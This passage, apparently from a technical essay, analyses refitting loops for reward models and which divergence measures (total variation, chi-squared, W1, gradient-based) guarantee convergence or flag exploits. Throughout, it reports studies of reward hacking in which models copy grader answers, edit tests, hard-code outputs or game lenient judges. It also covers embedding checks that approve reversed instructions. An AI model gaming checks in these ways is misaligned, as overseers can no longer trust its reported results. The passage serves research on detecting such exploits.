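Both sides are partly right, because they have different uses in mind. Chi-squared is hard to improve on as a measure of how little we can learn about the new policy from the old judgements, but it is too strict as a condition for convergence, because a refitting loop collects judgements of the new outputs before it fits the next model.

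Exact infinities are rare for language models, which give every text some positive probability unless the sampling rule cuts off unlikely words. Under a KL penalty, chi-squared may even be small. If a refit changes the scores by amounts that lie within a range R, and λ is the strength of the penalty, no output's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(R/λ), and

χ² ≤ sinh²(R/(2λ)).

With R = λ this is 0.27, however rare the exploit was. An exploit can go from 10⁻¹² to 1% in one refit only if R is at least 23λ.

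For the simple reward-model loop, the chi-squared bound gives the condition γλ > 2.8, which is slightly weaker than the γλ > 4 required under total variation. The policy may then make an output up to about 4.1 times as likely as the base policy does, compared with 2.7 times under total variation. That is still far too small an increase for a one-in-a-trillion exploit to be likely to appear in samples.

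Mixing old and new data is another way to avoid infinite values. With the reference ½P + ½Q, no density ratio exceeds 2, because the reference gives every output at least half of its probability under P. The average ratio under P is therefore at most 2, and

χ²(P‖½P + ½Q) ≤ 1.

Mixing new data into the reference lowers the value for the exploit that goes from one in a trillion to one in a hundred from 10⁸ to 0.005, but it also removes much of what made chi-squared distinctive. The mixed version always lies between TV² and TV. It gives 0.0001 for the answer that went from 50% to 51%, so the exploit's value is still larger, but by a factor of 50 instead of 250 billion. A smaller share of new data in the reference keeps more of the contrast. With a share of 0.1%, the exploit's value is about 10, and the largest possible value is 999.

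Even with mixing, the convergence theorem does not apply. If each round trains on an equal mixture of the latest data and the previous round's data, a new output appears in the current training set but not in the previous one, so the divergence between the two sets is still infinite.

Even the finite value above scales wrongly with the exploit's share. A new exploit with share α contributes about α/2 to it, and the theorem takes the square root. Reducing the share by a factor of 100, from 1% to 0.01%, reduces the root only by a factor of 10, from 0.07 to 0.007. If the exploit's share grows in proportion to the change in the model, no finite ε satisfies the sensitivity condition for models very close together.

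## Measuring the shift through the loss, or doing without a distance

W1, total variation and chi-squared all compare outputs, but a refit responds only to the average gradient of the loss. We could measure the change in that average directly, with

d(P, Q) = max ‖average of ∇ℓ(z; φ) over P − average of ∇ℓ(z; φ) over Q‖,

where the maximum runs over all available models φ. Suppose d(D(θ), D(θ′)) is at most ε′‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models. The contraction proof then needs nothing more about the data. It gives

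γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ε′‖θ − θ′‖,

so refitting converges at rate ε′/γ if ε′ is below γ.

Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove the theorem in this form, requiring strong convexity only of the average loss, not of the loss at every data point. They also show that the threshold is sharp. With the loss ½(θ − z)² and all data at z = θ + 1, both ε′ and γ are 1. Each refit adds 1 to θ, so no stable point exists.

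### Distances defined by test functions

An integral probability metric measures the distance between two distributions as the largest difference between their averages of any test function in a fixed set. W1, total variation and d are all integral probability metrics.

| Distance | Test functions |
|---|---|
| W1 | all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of ground distance |
| Total variation | all functions with values between 0 and 1 |
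| d | the loss gradient's component in any direction, at any available model |

Total variation needs only functions that are 1 on some event and 0 elsewhere, which is why Mahrous and Di Pietro could use it to control coverage. The square root of χ²(P‖Q) is the largest difference over functions whose mean square under Q is at most 1. Since that set of functions changes with Q, chi-squared does not quite belong to the family, and neither does KL.

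The earlier theorems use their conditions on the loss only to bound d, by β·W1, 2M·TV or M·√χ², so the rate ε′/γ is never worse than the rate from any of these distances. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020) prove the β·W1 bound in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* and call it well known.

It also avoids their typical errors. In the earlier example where "Certainly" replaces "Sure" in every answer, d is at most 0.001, although total variation is 1. In the counterexample of Mofakhami and colleagues, W1 shrinks with ε while the loop alternates between two models. Between those two rounds, d is 8.25γ for every ε. The models are 1 apart in the parameter u, so ε′ is far above γ and the theorem correctly gives no guarantee.

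Measuring the shift through the loss helps only a little in the simple reward-model loop with a KL penalty. When the scores change, the average gradient changes by its covariance with the score changes, divided by λ. With feature lists of length at most 1, this gives ε′ ≤ 2/λ, so the loop converges if γλ > 2. Total variation required γλ > 4, and chi-squared required γλ > 2.8. The policy may now make an output up to about 7.4 times as likely as the base policy does, which is still far too little to make a one-in-a-trillion exploit likely.

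A developer also needs judgements of the new outputs to compute d, because the gradient depends on those judgements. Total variation requires only the policy's probabilities, so the developer can compute it before anyone has judged the new outputs.

### A classifier that adjusts to the measured shift

Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, turned a measure of this kind into an algorithm. Their classifier minimizes

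½‖θ‖² + C · average of max(0, 1 − y·θᵀφ(x)),

where the label y is 1 or −1, φ(x) is a list of features, and C is the weight of the data. The margin of a point is y·θᵀφ(x), and a point adds to the loss only if its margin is below 1. A kernel, which is a function that computes products of feature lists without writing the lists out, lets the classifier draw curved boundaries.

Let a and b again be the refits after deploying θ and θ′, and let v be the unit vector pointing from a to b. Sensitivity is defined using the sum of y·vᵀφ(x) over the points with margin below 1 under b, divided by the size of the whole dataset. This quantity must differ between D(θ) and D(θ′) by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. Under this condition, each refit multiplies the distance between two models by at most εC, so the loop converges if εC < 1.

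The measured quantity is a difference in gradients, taken at one model and in one direction, though Zhong and colleagues describe it as a difference in prediction errors. A model can have equal errors on two datasets even when the refits are far apart. Under squared error, for example, the model θ = 0 has the same loss whether all outcomes are 1 or all are −1, but refitting gives θ = 1 in the first case and θ = −1 in the second.

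Their algorithm estimates ε after each round and sets C to 0.49/ε. The next refit does not exist yet, so the estimate uses the last two deployed models in place of a and b. Changing C also changes the refits and therefore ε. The theorem assumes a fixed loss, so it does not strictly cover the algorithm. Lowering C also pulls the model towards zero, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that stronger regularization of this kind can eliminate the meaningful stable points.

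The main experiment used financial records of 220 bankrupt and 220 solvent Taiwanese companies. In the simulated response, companies shifted 85 of their 95 features, and some bankrupt ones became solvent. As the response went from weakest to strongest, the method's accuracy fell from 88% to 81%, while that of the best of six rival methods fell from 80% to 74%. Part of this lead may come from the kernel, since most of the rivals fitted linear models.

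The evidence for convergence is weaker. Zhong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between successive models, which is 1 if they point the same way, and averaged it over the rounds after the twentieth. The average was 0.79 under the weakest response and 0.51 under the strongest. At 0.51, successive models were about 59° apart, so the loop had clearly not settled. Random label changes in a sample of 440 companies may explain this. On a simpler synthetic dataset with a curved boundary, the similarity was above 0.98.

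### When the judges miss the exploit

The main objection to loss-based distances is that they depend on the labels. Suppose a reward model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, the score it gives to a confident answer. The policy bluffs more as this score rises, so a share θ of its confident answers contains invented facts. Sound answers are worth 0.8 and those with invented facts are worth 0. Judges rate the latest answers, and the refit sets θ to the average rating, which minimizes the squared error ½(θ − y)² over the ratings y.

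If the judges catch a share c of the inventions and rate the others 0.8, the average rating is 0.8(1 − cθ). For this loss, d is the difference between two average ratings, so ε′ = 0.8c. Since γ is 1, the loop always converges.

| Inventions caught | ε′ | Stable θ, also the share of inventions | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Half | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
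| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The measured shift shrinks as the outcome gets worse. If the judges catch nothing, the loop reaches its stable point in one refit and keeps rewarding a policy that invents facts in 80% of its confident answers. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed but can't tell whether those ideas are reasonable outside it.

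Defenders can reply that no distance on outputs corrects wrong labels either. Total variation has a sensitivity of 1 in every row of the table, because the share of inventions changes one for one with θ. But the refits use the same ratings whichever distance the developer prefers, so the stable point is the same.

This reply seems right about convergence, which is all that d is meant to establish. It is less convincing if the developer also wants a warning. When θ goes from 0 to 0.8 and the judges notice nothing, d is 0 but total variation is 0.8. A developer who watches only d would not see that most of the outputs have changed, and so would have no reason to ask experts to check a few of them.

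### Stability without any bound on the shift

Farina and Perdomo do not assume a sensitivity bound. Their result uses regret, which is a learner's total loss after T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, on the same data. A learner is no-regret if its regret per round goes to zero even when an opponent picks each data point after seeing the model. The distribution map can be treated as one such opponent, so the result holds however strongly or abruptly the distribution changes with the model.

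Such a learner reaches a stable mixture, a probability distribution over models from which the developer draws the model to deploy. Each model causes its own data, and the mixture is stable if its average loss is no higher than that of any fixed model on the combined data.

Farina and Perdomo prove that if the loss is bounded, the models deployed over T rounds, drawn with equal probability, form a mixture that is stable up to a gap of regret/T. The mixture's disadvantage against any fixed rival is the average, over the rounds, of the expected difference in loss on D(θ), where θ is the model deployed in that round. Each round's data point is a fresh draw from D(θ), so replacing the expected difference with the observed one introduces errors that average out to zero. The observed differences add up to at most the regret, so their average is at most regret/T.

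The earlier example, where the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, shows what randomization adds. No single model is stable, but if the developer refits on all data so far instead of only the latest, the models run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2. About half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed prediction has a loss below 1/4 on them, and the deployed models' loss comes close to 1/4. Their average does not work as a single model, because deploying 1/2 makes every outcome 0.

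For strongly convex losses, refitting on all data so far has no regret, and the gap is at most

(G²/2γ) · (1 + ln T)/T,

where G is the largest length of the gradient. Wolf and colleagues' best variant also pooled the data from all rounds, although the theorem does not cover their neural networks. The theorem also extends to data that depend on every model deployed so far, as when each round continues training the previous policy instead of restarting from the base policy.

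In the simple reward-model loop with γ = 0.1 and parameters of length at most 5, G is 2.5. Convergence to a single model required γλ > 2, so λ had to be above 20. The mixture result holds for any λ, and even for a policy that always picks the top-scoring output. But guaranteeing a gap of 0.1, when random guessing has a loss of 0.69, takes about 2,800 rounds, each with a newly trained policy, while Wolf and colleagues ran only four. The developer would also have to keep every policy from the 2,800 rounds and draw one at random for each answer.

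Farina and Perdomo's follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of rounds to roughly the number of parameters times log(1/gap). Ignoring constants and smaller factors, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 23 rounds with 10 parameters and 2,300 with 1,000, so the result is no help for a reward model with billions of parameters.

### How mixtures avoid the hardness results

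Finding a single stable model is a fixed-point problem, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that it is hard even for the loss ½‖θ − z‖² with data that shift linearly with the model. At a precision of 0.001, the problem is already PPAD-hard if εβ/γ is allowed to reach 1.07. Any method that learns about the loop only through refits may need exponentially many refits in the number of parameters.

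Stable mixtures are easier to find than single stable models. A developer who knows the rival model in advance can tie with it by deploying the same model. For convex losses, the minimax theorem from game theory then implies that some mixture comes arbitrarily close to tying with all rivals at once. Farina and Perdomo's follow-up also shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1 and a mixture meets a slightly stricter definition of stability, the average of its models is itself stable. When εβ/γ is above 1, this is not guaranteed, so the hardness result for single models still holds.

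The theorem fails without convexity. For example, if the loss is 1 − (z − θ)² with θ between 0 and 1, and the data always land at z = θ, then every deployed model has a loss of 1. But on the combined data from any mixture of models, either the fixed model θ = 0 or the fixed model θ = 1 has an average loss of at most 3/4, so no mixture is stable to within less than 1/4. Deep reward models also have non-convex losses, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The rates also require a limit G on the gradient at every output a policy might produce, the same condition on unseen outputs that total variation needed.

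### Why a stable mixture can still be bad

Regret compares the learner with other models only on the data the learner caused, so it doesn't account for the much better data that a different model might have caused. In the example with invented facts, a no-regret learner whose judges catch nothing also ends up at θ = 0.8.

In Miller and colleagues' example, where refitting converges to the worst model, both the best and the worst outcomes can be stable. If θ may lie between −R and R, the two endpoints are the best models, and deploying each half the time gives the lowest possible loss. This mixture is stable because the combined data average to zero and no fixed model can get below a loss of 0 on them. The worst model, θ = 0, is also stable on its own, and both gradient descent and refitting on all data so far converge to it. The stricter definition that allows averaging rules out the good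 mixture and leaves only the worst model.

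## Whether exploits are new outputs, and how much a rare output can change

If an exploit grows to 1% of a policy's outputs, the total variation (TV) distance between the old and new policies is about 0.01, however rare the exploit was before. The chi-squared divergence can be moderate, huge or infinite, depending on that earlier rarity. How much either number matters depends on how probable exploits are before a policy trains against a proxy, and on how far a change in a small share of the outputs can move an average.

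### What "never seen" means for a language model

Since language models give nearly every text some positive probability, an output nobody has seen is usually just very rare. If an output is missing from n independent samples, its probability is probably below 3/n, but we can't tell from the sample how far below.

In 2026 the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned a language model on solutions that cheat flawed code checkers, and measured how often it cheated in ways that were not in its training data. Four kinds of cheating did not appear in the first three measurements, each of about 4,000 attempts. The model used them in 0.1% of attempts at the next measurement and 44% at the last. With no cases in 4,000 attempts, the true rate at the first measurement could plausibly have been as high as about 0.075%. At that rate, chi-squared from the first measurement to the last is about 260 and KL is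 2.5. If the rate was 10⁻¹², chi-squared is 2 × 10¹¹ and KL is 11.5. TV is 0.44 in both cases.

EleutherAI also tried to estimate rates too low to measure by starting the model's reasoning with text that tends to lead to exploits, then correcting for how improbable that text was. Across all kinds of cheating, this gave a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ at the first checkpoint, where the measured rate was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. With a final rate of 61%, chi-squared is about 10⁸ using the estimate and 1,300 using the measured rate, and KL is 11.3 using the estimate and 4.3 using the measured rate. The method seems to have missed the usual way early exploits happened. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so they looked more like accidents than plans.

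Extreme-value theory may allow better extrapolation. The 2025 paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used it to forecast how often queries would trigger behaviours that never appeared in an evaluation. Its forecasts worked well, whereas fitting a log-normal distribution gave estimates that were far too low. A single known text needs no extrapolation, because the model assigns it an exact probability. The difficulty is that countless different texts can carry out the same exploit.

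### Exploit rates before and after training

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that offered shortcuts, such as copying the answers from a file meant for the grader. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and pretraining but was trained with reinforcement learning directly afterward, took one in 13.9%.

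Let us treat all shortcuts as one output with q = 0.006 before and a probability of 0.139 after. The share α of other outputs that the shortcuts replaced is then 0.133/0.994 = 0.134, and the earlier formulas give

TV = α(1 − q) = 0.133,

KL = 0.139·ln(0.139/0.006) + 0.861·ln(0.861/0.994) = 0.31,

χ² = α²(1/q − 1) = 3.0.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles that a model could pass either by solving the puzzle or by editing the test. They then tried the models on ordinary programming problems. Among one model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41%.

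| Comparison | Before | After | TV | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman, standard tasks | 0.6% | 13.9% | 0.13 | 0.31 | 3.0 |
| Thaman, harder tasks | 3.9% | 22.3% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | 4% | 41% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| EleutherAI | 0.029% | 61% | 0.61 | 4.3 | 1,300 |

On Thaman's harder tasks, both models cheat more. TV between the two models is larger than on the standard tasks, but chi-squared is less than a third as large. Chi-squared also depends heavily on DeepSeek-V3's cheating rate, which is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 2.6%. If we keep the other model's rate at 13.9%, chi-squared falls from 19 to 0.5 across that interval, while TV stays between 0.11 and 0.14.

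These comparisons differ in design. Neither of Thaman's two models is an earlier version of the other, and Thaman calls the comparison observational. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates, because hard-coding an answer and tampering with a grader are different mechanisms. Still, these rates suggest that exploits, taken as a kind of behaviour, often start at between one in a few thousand and a few in a hundred.

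The values in the table are also lower bounds, because they treat every exploit as the same output, and splitting an event into separate texts can only raise these distances. The exact text of an exploit can be new even when the behaviour is familiar. If the 13.9% consisted of a single text that the old policy gave once in 10³⁰ answers, chi-squared would be 2 × 10²⁸. This is plausible because training can settle on a stock exploit. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models overrode the checking function in practically every case of cheating.

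A rare output can become several times as common while chi-squared stays small. If an output with small probability q becomes r times as common, chi-squared is about q(r − 1)². According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for one ChatGPT personality accidentally favoured creature metaphors, and mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. If the word went from 0.1% of answers to 0.275%, chi-squared would be about 0.003. The habit was slow to correct because GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. Although OpenAI removed the reward signal, GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

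### New behaviour or amplified behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new behaviour or only makes rare behaviour common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) prompted much of the debate by comparing models before and after training over many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), models often catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions when k is large, which suggests that they could already produce the successful outputs before that training.

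*What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 figures are consistent with solving 20 and then 19 of 30 problems, so the drop may reflect a single problem.

*KARL* (2026) found the opposite for an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of training, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the untrained model's best in sixteen. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found both patterns, with up to 512 attempts per problem. A model that had learned only the separate skills did not catch up with its trained version, but one that had memorized their combinations caught up within 32 attempts.

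None of these numbers of attempts is enough to distinguish a new behaviour from a rare one. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and training raises this to 50%. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is then 15% for sixteen attempts before training and 75% for two attempts after it. Such an amplification would produce a result like KARL's. Even after 512 failed attempts, the probability of success on each attempt could still be one in several hundred.

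*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) offers a stricter test. Training expands a model's capabilities if the model can now solve a problem that the untrained model could not solve in any number of attempts. But if every text has positive probability, the untrained model would eventually solve every problem, so hardly any training could pass this test. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also points out that when the number of attempts, k, is very large, some of the successes are lucky guesses.

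For choosing a distance, the dispute is about how small q is. Behaviour that counts as "created" in these studies has a prior probability below roughly 1/500. If it grows to half of the outputs, chi-squared is above about 125, but nothing in the debate implies an infinite value.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains why amplifying a rare output is easy to mistake for creating a new one. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the odds of an output that scores Δ above all the alternatives by e^(Δ/λ). If the output's base probability is 10⁻¹², a lead of 20λ raises it to only 0.05%, but 25λ raises it to 7% and 30λ to 91%. Someone who samples a few hundred outputs would probably not see it at 20λ but would find it in most samples at 30λ.

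### What a policy can find by sampling

The formula describes the best policy, but training usually reinforces only outputs that the policy happens to produce. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested how much this matters by training a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained policy fit any of 14 known patterns of this kind. A training run draws 76,800 answers, and no run led to exploitation without further preparation.

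Lyu and colleagues then mixed the patterns into the fine-tuning data, each at 0.3% to 4%. One or more patterns took over in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and in no runs on easy ones. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training reinforces it more strongly. The first pattern to take off was always the one with the highest product of the policy's rate of producing it and the judge's rate of accepting it. Either rate alone predicted this less well. Each pattern that took off had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times beforehand.

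Khalifa and colleagues found similar evidence. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning started from the published model. They then fine-tuned the other six on a stronger model's solutions, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. One model that had not cheated before ended up cheating in 85% of its sampled answers. When they removed the examples of cheating first and kept everything else the same, cheating stayed near zero throughout. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that one family of models learned to cheat very slowly unless it was prompted to look for exploits.

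If training draws N answers and has to find the exploit by chance, q is unlikely to be much below 1/N. Chi-squared from the untrained to the trained policy, with the exploit as one output, is then at most about N, or 76,800 in a run like Lyu and colleagues'. Longer runs raise this limit. A policy is therefore least likely to find the exploits that would make chi-squared largest.

One of at least two ways around this ceiling is a proxy that gives partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model reproduced a target film quotation about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only the full quotation earned a reward, but the rate reached nearly 50% when partial progress was rewarded. Reward models give graded scores, so they could probably lead a policy to very rare exploits in the same way. Suppose an exploit combines ten independent features,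 each present in 5% of answers. The full combination has a probability of about 10⁻¹³, but the policy can pick up the features one at a time.

The other is generalization. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and fitted a simulator in which cheating on one problem makes cheating on others more likely. Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to tamper with tests or puzzles in one environment and hard-coded the visible answers in another.

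The starting rate also doesn't determine how fast an exploit spreads. Deng and colleagues found that some policies with a higher initial rate took longer to reach cheating in half of their answers. Drawing more answers per problem could make this happen sooner. In one environment, ordinary wrong solutions were at first much more common than hard-coded answers among those that passed only the example tests, yet hard-coded answers took over. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, among models that cheated less than 5% of the time, those that seemed from a probe to have internalized the proxy were cheating 37% of the time only twenty training steps later. A small total variation distance in one round is therefore weak evidence about the next round.

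A developer who refits often may get small values of chi-squared between rounds too. If an exploit's share doubles from q to 2q in one round, chi-squared is q/(1 − q). About 33 doublings take an exploit from 10⁻¹² to 1%. Chi-squared stays below 0.01 in each of them, but it is 10⁸ between the first policy and the last. To notice the exploit before it becomes common, the developer would have to compare each new policy with the base policy as well as with the previous round's policy.

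### How a tiny share can carry a large average

Heavy-tailed scores allow a large rise in the average score with very little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove this by constructing a new policy from the old one. Let the average score under the old policy be 0. For a gain c and a threshold t above c, let S be the old probability of a score above t. The new policy multiplies the probabilities of all outputs scoring above t by one common factor, so that they sum to c/t, and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion.

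The extra probability c/t − S moves from outputs with a negative average score to outputs that score more than t. The average therefore rises by at least

(c/t − S)·t = c − tS,

and tS goes to 0 as t grows, because the average is finite. For large t, the cost in KL is at most about

(c/t)·ln(1/S).

In a heavy tail, for every positive a, S exceeds e^(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then ln(1/S) is less than a·t, and the cost is less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, a high enough threshold makes the cost arbitrarily small.

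For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t ≥ 1, and c is 10. The average score above t is then 1.5t, so the gain is about 15 instead of 10. The last column shows the largest gain that the same KL allows if scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1.

| t | Old share above t | New share | Gain | TV | KL | Chi-squared | Largest gain, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
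| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 10⁵ | 0.55 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁸ | 0.02 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 15 | 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10¹¹ | 0.0009 |

TV and KL both shrink towards zero while the gain stays the same. W1 is 15 in every row if the ground distance is the difference in score. Chi-squared grows, and it bounds the gain, which cannot exceed the standard deviation times √χ². With a standard deviation of 0.87, a gain of 15 requires a chi-squared of at least 300. This bound fails if the variance is infinite, as in the earlier example with probability 1/t². *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related guarantee for Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²). The guarantee covers many heavy tails, but not ones as heavy as those in these examples.

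With light tails, the construction requires too much KL. For standard normal scores, raising the share of outputs that score above 10 to one tenth adds about 1 to the average and requires a KL of 5, while shifting the whole distribution by 1 requires only 0.5. Multiplying each probability by an exponential function of the score raises the average by a given amount with the least KL. Kwa and colleagues use this to prove that for light tails the gain goes to zero as KL does.

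The heavy-tail theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Even the first row relies on outputs with a total probability of 10⁻⁹, and only about one in 13,000 runs of 76,800 samples would include such an output by chance. Kwa and colleagues accept that the result depends on how training proceeds. They also note that a model with a limited text length has finitely many outputs, so its scores are bounded and can resemble a heavy tail only up to some point.

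### Tails in actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens (words or parts of words), and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. The larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, but these sequences are less like a real policy's outputs than the chat model's texts are.

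Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran an automated search for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of −1339.70 under the chat model. This is the string behind the KL of 13.35 mentioned earlier, for a policy that gives it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before:

0.01 · (1339.70 − 4.61) = 13.35.

TV is 0.01, as for any new output with this share, and chi-squared is about 10⁵⁷⁸, but the average score barely moves. Kwa and colleagues state the gain as 0.02571, but the figures they print, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), give 0.019. Adding 0.3329 instead of subtracting it gives 0.02571, so the chat model's average was probably −0.3329, printed without its minus sign. With the same KL, a policy could instead keep only the best 1.6 outputs in a million. TV is the most informative of the three numbers here, because the string's score is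 not extreme and the size of chi-squared reflects only how improbable the string was.

This offers limited reassurance, and only about two reward models from before mid-2024. A sample of 16,000 gives almost no information about outputs rarer than one in several thousand, and a single search method may miss the highest score. Later work also suggests that a single conclusion about the tail is too coarse for a whole reward model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) lets the tail differ from prompt to prompt. Its rewards have a fixed maximum, so it uses "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that many answers score close to that maximum.

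Light tails do not rule out exploits either. Kwa and colleagues' guarantee of good outcomes assumes that the proxy's error is independent of the true value, which they doubt holds in practice. In one of their examples, the true value is normally distributed. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Almost all outputs with extremely high scores then score that high because of error. The true value of these outputs approaches 1 (not 0, as the paper states) as their scores rise, because a higher true value between −1 and 1 makes a high score more likely.

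Many of the training runs above used a simpler proxy, a test or judge that passes or fails each answer. This reward has no tail, so the earlier TV bound for limited losses applies. An exploit can add much to the average reward only by becoming common, which also makes TV large.

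## Whether similar outputs do similar harm

Total variation (TV) counts every move of probability equally, whereas W1 counts short moves for less. Weighting moves by distance helps only if outputs that are close together have similar consequences. If harm changes by at most K per unit of ground distance, average harm changes by at most K·W1. The convergence theorem similarly assumes that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of ground distance. Similar consequences are plausible for loan applicants, because a slightly different record usually means a slightly different risk, but less so for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

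### Three ground distances for text

Edit distance is the smallest number of character or word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, treats the character version as the proper basis for claims about how fast a language model's output can change. When W1 is computed with edit distance, it is never smaller than TV, by the earlier inequality, so a small W1 means that little probability has moved.

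Embeddings give a graded distance between texts. Developers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way. For embeddings of length 1, the Euclidean distance is √(2 − 2·cosine). That distance can be tiny for two different texts, which removes this protection.

A token cost table lists a distance for every pair of tokens and is used to compare two policies one token at a time. These distances usually come from embeddings too. Because the vocabulary is finite, a developer can at least look up the smallest distance in the table, which is impossible for distances between all possible texts.

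### One changed verb

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. One test item read "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". A version that began "Administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.9608 to the original (a distance of 0.28). The lowest cosine similarity for a faithful rewrite was 0.869 (a distance of 0.51).

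Suppose a policy always gives the first instruction, and after a refit gives a different text in 1% of cases. The table compares the reversal, which counts as one changed word, with a faithful rewrite that changes ten words and is at a distance of 0.51.

| New text in 1% of answers | TV | W1, words changed | W1, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed instruction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0028 |
| Faithful rewrite | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0051 |

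Under both ground distances, the harmless change is the larger one.

This limits what W1 can add to TV. Let M be the largest length of the gradient, and suppose that two outputs a distance δ apart get opposite verdicts, which give them opposite gradients of length M. Then β is at least 2M/δ, so the W1 bound is at least (2M/δ)·W1, while the TV bound is 2M·TV. W1 therefore gives a better bound only if

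W1/TV < δ,

which means roughly that the moving probability travels less far than the distance between the two opposites.

In edit distance, a one-word reversal has δ = 1, and the ratio W1/TV is never below 1. Edit distance is safe, but if such reversals are possible, W1 with edit distance can never provide the intended improvement on the TV bound for a refitting loop.

Embeddings could do better if rewordings were closer together than reversals, but in Frias's data they were not. The closest of 56 changes that broke the meaning had a cosine of 0.9997, a distance of 0.024, while the closest faithful rewrite was 0.12 away. Some of the 56 changes only weakened an instruction, for instance from "must" to "should", so not all of them would reverse a judge's verdict. The software approved all 56 because it flagged a change only when the cosine was below 0.60.

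This happens because cosine depends mostly on wording. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. When Frias compared naturally written reversals and paraphrases, the reversal moved the embedding less in all 180 cases. With the overlap in wording held constant, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Under that control, the two best encoders ranked the paraphrase as closer to the original than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. So embeddings contain information about meaning, but differences in wording can outweigh it. The test sets were small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording.

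*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example with a different encoder. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of similarity between texts rests mainly on topic, and a sentence and its negation have the same topic.

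### A penalty that treats "kitten" as close to "cat"

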